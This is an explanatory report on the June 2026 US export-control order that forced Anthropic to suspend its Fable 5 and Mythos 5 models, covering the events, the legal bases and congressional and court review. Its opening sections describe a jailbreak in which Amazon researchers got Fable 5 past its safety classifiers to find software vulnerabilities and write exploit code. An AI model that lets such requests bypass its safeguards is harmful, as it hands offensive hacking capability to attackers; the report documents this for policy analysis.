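# Export controls on a frontier AI developer and their effect on voluntary safety review

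## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. The United States has applied them to machine tools, encryption software and computer chips, among other things. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce used them for the first time to cut off a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The department barred foreign persons from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Eighteen days later, the department withdrew the controls.

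Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to volunteer their strongest models for government testing before launch. The episode raised the larger question of whether developers can still trust that invitation. Answering it requires some knowledge of how these models reach their users, how export law works, and what happened in June.

### Models, safeguards and licenses

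A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. It is a very large file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so Anthropic and its main American rivals keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access instead. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the company's servers process it and send back only the answer. This is called a hosted model, and people anywhere in the world can use it without the weights leaving the company's servers.

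Hosting also lets the company put safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation as it happens and block the model from answering when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behavior. A universal jailbreak is far more worrying because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. In June, officials and company staff all talked about "a jailbreak" of Fable 5 but disagreed completely about which kind it was.

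The export controls in this case are dual-use controls, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through a detailed set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually imposes a license requirement, which means a company needs its approval before going through with a given transaction. This is formally milder than a ban, but it has the same effect on a company that has no license and doesn't know when it might get one. Going ahead without a license can bring civil and criminal penalties.

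The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover intangible technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa counts as one.

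Until June 2026, export controls had affected AI almost entirely through restrictions on hardware, mainly advanced chips, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Biden administration briefly added model weights to the control list in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule. Nobody had yet enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

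### From the executive order to the shutdown

Anthropic already had poor relations with parts of the government. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

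In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. Through a program named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders and providers of critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic consulted the government on this work, and relations between them seemed to improve.

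The Trump administration was meanwhile undecided about how to handle such models. Trump first put off signing an order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A few weeks later, on June 2, he signed a slimmer version, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under its framework, developers may offer the government "covered frontier models", those with sufficiently advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days of testing before release. The law firm Alston & Bird stressed in a client summary that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

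A week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the version for general use. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival one), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. According to the company's early figures, this happens in less than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

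This arrangement explains much of the alarm that followed. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release without new safeguards. Now anyone with an account could use one, and the classifiers were the main barrier between ordinary customers and its hacking abilities. A flaw in them could in principle give users access to Mythos. The two sides never agreed on the technical question of whether the flaw that was found did so.

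Within days, researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. The finding had reached senior officials by Thursday, June 11. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with the administration that week. Jassy called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

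Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. From then on, the company needed a license to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it to a foreign person within the United States, as Axios first reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Reuters, which later saw a copy of the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick invoked a power in ECRA to control emerging technologies essential to national security and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that it covered a hosted model.

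Anthropic cut off American users too, although Lutnick had not ordered it to. The requirement took effect at once, and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to be sure no foreign person used Fable 5 was to shut it off for everyone. The model was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The controls also covered the company's foreign staff, so some of the people who might have repaired the safeguards could no longer access the model.

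### The way back

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Senior technical staff from Anthropic had by then traveled to Washington, and on Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no clear next step. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

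The government first eased the order on June 26, for Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipient was an organization on an attached list, a foreign employee of such an organization, or a foreign employee of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under control, as did Mythos 5 for everyone else. Mythos 5 had a small number of known users whom the government could approve by name, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

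On the evening of Tuesday, June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It had also made commitments on security and future cooperation, and Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke them, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Accounts put the length of the affair at either 18 or 19 days. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, Wednesday, July 1.

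Lutnick announced that his department had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the order of June 2 did not require Anthropic to get anyone's approval for it. The government was also involved in an OpenAI release. In the last week of June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request, as Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

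### The hours before the letter

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. If Anthropic refused a reasonable request to repair a dangerous flaw, the letter looks like a last resort after persuasion failed. But other developers would have reason to worry about similar treatment if officials demanded a shutdown within the hour and would not say why.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly the White House's AI czar, posted the official version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei replied that the jailbreak was not serious, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls only after he refused. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the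 continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

Another official, speaking anonymously, told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull Fable 5. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first refused to do anything, saying there was no real issue. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this launch would be the first test case for the June 2 order. If so, that helps explain why officials took the company's answer so badly. An unnamed official complained in the same report that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not come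 to the phone. A source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic's account of the day begins later. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Amodei and his colleagues then argued to officials that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. That evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The letter gave no specifics either. The company added,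 "We believe this is a misunderstanding." People close to Anthropic have since insisted that it never refused to fix anything.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, officials asked on Friday for Fable 5 to be taken down, and Anthropic answered that the finding was minor. The models were still running at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired. Whatever its exact words, the company did not withdraw the models when officials asked.

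The main dispute is over the other half of Sacks's sentence, the offer to let Anthropic fix the flaw and keep selling. People speaking for Anthropic remember only a demand for withdrawal. Ninety minutes would in any case have been very little time to build and test a new safeguard, and the company did not announce the one that blocks Amazon's technique until June 30. Officials may well have meant "fix it or pull it" while Anthropic heard "pull it", and an argument about whether the flaw mattered may then have sounded to the officials like a refusal to do either. This is a guess, but it fits both sides' statements better than assuming that one side is lying.

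There is no published record of the calls to support either account. Sacks gave his account under his own name, while the denial that Anthropic refused a fix comes from unnamed people, and neither of the company's two public posts describes the calls. Anthropic complained about verbal evidence, but in the same statement it wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it took to be the basis of the directive. Herrera and Nolan add that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic of what it found. The government may well have told the company almost nothing, but by Friday evening the company had a fair idea of what the problem was.

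The official side also gave two explanations that cannot both be complete. On the night of the letter, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened". A day later, Sacks said that the matter should be easy to resolve and that the ball was in Anthropic's court. If the government wanted time to strengthen its own defenses, no repair by Anthropic on Friday afternoon would have been enough.

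### What remains unconfirmed

China's role in the decision is the least settled part of the story. Albergotti reported on June 13, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not specify which group it was, how it gained access, or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. The letter does not resolve the question. Lutnick named China and Russia, but according to Reuters, he was describing a risk that military intelligence users there could deploy the models, which is not evidence that a breach had occurred.

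An earlier dispute may explain the suspicion. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic agreed there had been a problem with a global telecommunications company, but said Anthropic had revoked the company's access without any such threat. Later press accounts named SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for considering it linked to China. None of these reports establishes whether the company is the "China-linked group".

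It is also unclear how Amazon came to test Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source quoted by Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. In the later reconstruction by Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the finding almost by accident, on a call scheduled for another purpose, and told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon will say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It matters whether the government commissioned a test of one company's product or received a tip.

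Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters much the same. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that Anthropic notified the government several times of the planned launch and that the government did not object. Not objecting is different from approving, particularly under a voluntary scheme in which officials have no formal approval to give. All three accounts come from Anthropic's side.

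The jailbreak may not have been what first led officials to consider export controls. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, responded to the controls by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building. Rozenshtein discusses this remark alongside the company's suspicion of a vendetta. Lutnick issued the order, however, so Hegseth's approval is weak evidence of the reasons for it.

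## How a private letter can impose a license requirement

The letter Anthropic received on June 12 was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for named transactions. Congress provided for such notices in ECRA, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to have ways of telling people that they need an export license, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*, 2021).

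The EAR tie this power to particular dangers. BIS lists nine provisions under which it can send a notice, including ones on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons work. Lutnick relied on the military intelligence provision, section 744.22(b), and on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which concerns emerging technology. Most of the legal dispute is about whether either ground can support an order that covered every foreign person.

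### From notice to license

BIS can send the letter without warning or a hearing. Congress gave this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the regulation gives it to BIS. Neither the statute nor the regulation specifies which official must sign the letter, and Secretary Lutnick signed this one himself.

Under section 744.22(b), BIS has to inform the company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of an item that the EAR already cover. Lutnick named two models but required a license for sending them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and section 744.22(b) does not require BIS to show a company its evidence.

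The requirement binds as soon as BIS informs the company. If goods are already on their way, the exporter has to stop them wherever they are until it has a license. That rule is workable for physical goods such as chips, but Anthropic was running a service with users all over the world, so the rule in effect treated every foreign customer's session as a shipment in transit.

The company can then apply for a license. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter on the form. Applications are free, and BIS has to give a reason if it refuses one. Congress recommended, but did not require, that BIS generally decide within 30 days, which is longer than the whole affair lasted.

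A company that goes ahead without a license risks criminal and civil penalties. For a willful violation, ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose a civil fine for each violation, willful or not, of up to $300,000 (adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can revoke the company's other licenses and bar it from exporting.

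For a hosted model, the words "each violation" matter more than the dollar figure. If Commerce counted every foreign user as one violation, 10,000 users would expose the company to $3 billion in civil fines before the inflation adjustment. Nobody has established that this is the right way to count, but few general counsels would want to risk a test case.

The June 12 letter had no expiry date, and only another letter from BIS could revise or rescind it. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He could reimpose them if Anthropic breached its commitments or if "circumstances change", which could mean almost anything. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the withdrawal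 letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and does not guarantee the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, so it was not neutral, but readers can easily check its observation against the sentence it quotes from the letter.

### Letters and published rules

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly before June to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters required licenses for dealings with specific counterparties that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often followed them with public restrictions on particular parties in China or elsewhere. The letter was a temporary way to stop a worrying sale while officials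 wrote a more general restriction.

The letter to Anthropic had the same form but named no suspect buyer. It covered everyone who was not American, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Commerce negotiated with Anthropic and then withdrew the letter without issuing a general rule, so other developers never learned what level of capability would have led to a similar letter.

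Rozenshtein explains the appeal of a letter by the delay it avoids, but the legal difference between a letter and a rule is smaller than this suggests. Agencies normally make rules by notice and comment, which means publishing a draft, inviting public comments and responding to them before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted BIS from this general federal requirement, so BIS can usually publish a binding rule without a comment period too.

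The letter mainly allows the government to avoid publicity. Everyone can read a published rule, and it binds a company's competitors as well. ECRA also requires the President to notify two congressional committees, with an explanation, before any amendment to the EAR, but a letter to one company does not amend the EAR and so does not require this notice. License applications and decisions are confidential under ECRA unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has applied.

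BIS took the slower route in this area in January 2021, when it published a rule to carry out ECRA's controls on support for foreign military intelligence services. There is also a middle course for new technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category of its list. Every developer would then know what level of capability concerns the government.

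### The military-intelligence ground

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a military-intelligence end use or reach a military-intelligence end user, whether directly or by "diversion". The provision covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two further groups, which include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

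BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military-intelligence end users and end uses more narrowly than those names suggest. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. This includes Russia's GRU but not China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency. BIS covers other government intelligence bodies in a separate section. An end use is developing, producing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of a military-intelligence end user.

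Suppose a GRU officer asks Fable 5 to find a flaw in a power company's software. The section covers exports to military-intelligence end users, and the officer belongs to one. It also covers military-intelligence end uses, but this request might not count as one because the officer may not be working on any listed military item. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk finding has a factual basis in the public record, given reports of the models' offensive abilities. A license requirement for users in China and Russia would therefore have been fairly easy to defend under this section, if using the model counts as an export.

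The worldwide requirement is much harder to defend, and the government's best argument rests on the word "diversion". A Chinese military hacker would probably use a front company in Singapore or a stolen Canadian login. If Anthropic cannot tell such people from ordinary customers, every foreign account carries some risk, and a requirement limited to China would be easy to evade.

This argument has some force, but it is too broad. The hacker could do just as much with a stolen American login, yet the letter did not restrict American users. Almost any powerful online product carries some risk that a foreign intelligence officer will gain access to an account. If that risk were enough, BIS could require a license for the worldwide use of most such products, and the word "specific" would no longer limit anything. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the company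 knew who they were and could have checked each of them.

The licensing procedure also shows that BIS wrote the section for cases involving military intelligence. An applicant must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. This makes sense for a sale that may end up with the GRU, but a hospital in Toronto would have nothing to report and would still face that presumption. Three days after the letter, Lutnick's department was meeting Anthropic's technical staff during talks about specific security issues, which suggests that officials never expected ordinary licensing to resolve the matter.

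Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this section an odd choice for an order against all foreign nationals, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, objected more broadly that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He thought an administration worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for a law about them.

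### The emerging-technology ground

Section 4817(b)(1) is a better basis for a worldwide order because it has no list of countries. It directs the Secretary to control certain technology that is essential to national security. The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress expected Commerce to send letters under this section.

The same sentence limits the Secretary to controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires the President to run an identification process involving the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The participants have to consider how the technology is developing abroad, whether controls would stop it spreading, and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The process also has to include a notice and comment period. That requirement was still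 in the April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) interpreted the then-new law as effectively requiring an interagency "regular order process".

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick wrote, and the government could hardly have put that model through the whole process in that time. Commerce could argue that the word "interim" would be pointless if officials had to finish the process before sending a letter. But the sentence allows interim controls on technology that the government has already identified, so the more natural reading is that they fill the gap between identification and a final rule. Commerce could also argue that the government had earlier identified a broader class of AI technology that includes the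 two models. That would be a much better answer if Commerce could produce the identification and show that the public had a chance to comment on it.

Section 4817 also contains an exception that probably doesn't help Anthropic. Congress said that the Secretary "shall not be required" to demand a license for a finished product that a company generally sells to its customers, but did not forbid him to demand one.

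The letter relied on section 4817 for its breadth and on section 744.22 for its speed. Citing both does not fix the weakness of either, because a license requirement for a Canadian software developer has to be lawful under at least one of them, and this one does not fit comfortably under either.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democratic members of the House, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), goes through the weak points of the order one after another:

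- **Authority:** They asked Lutnick to confirm every legal ground he relied on, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology. If he had not, they wanted to know what allowed him to skip it.
- **Evidence:** They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the evaluators. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard.
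- **The days before the letter:** They asked when and how officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also wanted to know whether officials had asked it to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and whether they had shown it the facts and given it a chance to respond.
- **The way out:** Four questions concerned the criteria and timetable for rescinding the requirement, restoring public access or granting a license, and who in the administration would decide.
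- **Other companies:** They asked whether Commerce had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would make a general rule if it meant to apply the control generally.

The members cited the wrong subsection for the notice process, but the process they described is in the statute. They asked for a reply by June 26, which turned out to be the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. ECRA requires Commerce to hand over export-control information when the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it. The four signed only as members of Congress and did not invoke that provision.

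Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that there had been no interagency review of the order, and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but that BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. One department can therefore impose a requirement alone, while a company seeking relief through a license has to satisfy several.

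Kessler's answer works reasonably well for section 744.22(b), which mentions only BIS. It fits awkwardly with section 4817, because that section defines identification as an interagency process. He may have meant only that nobody reviewed this particular letter, and that the technology had already been identified. If so, he left out the earlier identification, which would have been his strongest support.

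Kessler was also vague about the evidence. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, and named CAISI, the department's center for testing frontier models. BIS can properly rely on specialists, but Kessler did not say, at least in S&P Global's account, what CAISI had tested before June 12 or what it had found, as the four House members had asked.

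Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

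### What a court could review

A company that thinks a federal agency has treated it unfairly usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks support in the evidence or skips a required procedure. Congress largely ruled out such suits over export controls by exempting functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The main exception is for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a hearing on the record. Anthropic could have had that hearing only by defying the letter, which would also have risked prosecution.

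Despite the exemption, courts can still hear constitutional claims against Commerce and claims that an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave him. FedEx brought a claim of the second kind in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), arguing that ECRA did not let BIS punish carriers for shipments they did not know were illegal. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed to hear the claim but rejected it. To win such a claim, a challenger must show an extreme and obvious excess of power, not just that the agency's reading of the statute is debatable.

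That standard favors the government, because a judge might think section 744.22 fits a worldwide order poorly and still conclude that Lutnick's reading was not hopeless. A challenge based on the missing identification under section 4817 would be stronger, because Congress wrote that condition into the statute.

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic and political significance. Anthropic said its model had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, and Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. Congress was also still considering a separate bill on remote access to controlled technology. But ECRA expressly authorizes letters, and judges tend to be cautious about national security. It is also unclear how much a doctrine that resolves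 doubts against the agency would help in a case like FedEx's, where the appeals court's standard allows a judge to intervene only when there is hardly any doubt that the agency exceeded its power.

One customer, the litigation software startup Legion LegalTech, did sue, filing *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to strike down the order. *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that it also sought restored access during the case to prevent the destruction of its business.

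It mainly argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and the emergency-powers statute. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress exempted from emergency controls to protect things like books, films and news reports. Congress also barred Commerce from using ECRA to control anything the emergency statute exempts, and repeated the bar in section 4817, so the argument was relevant to both of Lutnick's grounds. Harvard Law Review, however, treats the exemption as a limit on the emergency statute that the EAR lack. It is also unclear whether a conversation with an AI model resembles a book in the relevant sense.

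Legion would have faced a question about whether the order caused its injury. The order did not cover American customers, so the government could have blamed their losses on Anthropic's decision to cut them off. Legion was in a better position than most because, as Mayer Brown notes, it had employees in Canada, and the order covered foreign persons there.

The court never decided any of this because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. Courts can sometimes keep a case alive after the government backs down if the government might do the same thing again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. But Legion had access to its model again and presumably saw little reason to keep paying for a test case.

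## What and whom the order covered

Because Legion dropped its suit, no court had to decide what Lutnick's order covered. In the sentence News Times quotes, he required a license for "the Mythos or Fable models" without explaining what he meant by a model. He could have meant the weights, the whole system that customers use, or the answers it gives them. A control on the weights would have been the easiest to defend legally but would hardly have affected the people using Fable 5.

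### What counts as technology

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. BIS defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for tasks such as installing and repairing one. The information can take almost any form, and BIS's examples include blueprints, manuals, formulae and "models". The word "models" doesn't help the government much, because Mayer Brown traces it back to at least 1996, long before anything like Fable 5.

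Parts of the EAR use a stricter word, "required", which covers only the information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product controlled at 400 MHz and above. A manufacturer reaches 399 MHz with three production techniques and 400 MHz by adding two more. It uses all five, but only the last two are "required".

In the EAR, BIS uses "necessary" in its basic definition and "required" mainly to decide what falls under an entry on its control list. Mayer Brown draws a simpler distinction, treating "required" as the test under the EAR and "necessary" as the test under the statute. With either word, the government has to say what the information is necessary or required for, and Lutnick did not.

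### The weights

The weights pass this test most easily. Nobody can run the model without them, so they are information necessary for using it. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. If Anthropic sent a copy of Mythos 5's weights to a company in Singapore, it would struggle to argue that this was not an export.

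A control on weights would apply to anyone abroad who received a copy and to any foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights. It would not cover ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, so a Russian intelligence officer with an account could keep using the model. Rozenshtein adds that in the long run the control would make foreign talent much harder to recruit.

### The earlier attempt to control weights

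The Biden administration had tried this kind of control in its last days. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 4E091 to its control list, covering the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and exporting their weights anywhere in the world would have required a license, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

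A threshold of this kind has a large advantage over a private letter because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts and know whether the rule will apply. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, since the threshold could miss a smaller model trained specifically for hacking and would cover a huge but harmless one.

BIS left out models whose weights are freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights once they are published. This is still rather odd, because a company could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights for everyone, including the governments BIS was worried about.

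The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although Commerce moved to rescind it in May 2025 and ordered its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the record in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce published a press release in two versions. On the web page it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. The record does not quite match Rozenshtein's account that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, or the Harvard Law Review account that BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

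The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew that rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091.

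When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, a worldwide control on the weights of the largest closed models was still legally in effect. Harvard Law Review thought it unlikely that Commerce could have used the control list, because it believed the entry had been removed. In principle, Lutnick could have told his staff to start enforcing the control. But he would have had to revive a rule his own department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and apply it to every developer above the threshold. The rule would also not have restricted people using Fable 5 through an ordinary account.

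### The model as a whole

Lutnick instead required a license for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. Mayer Brown says that if this means the models themselves, it is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Officials probably preferred this because they were worried about what people could do with the running system, and a control on the whole system could apply to every foreign customer if using a hosted model counts as an export.

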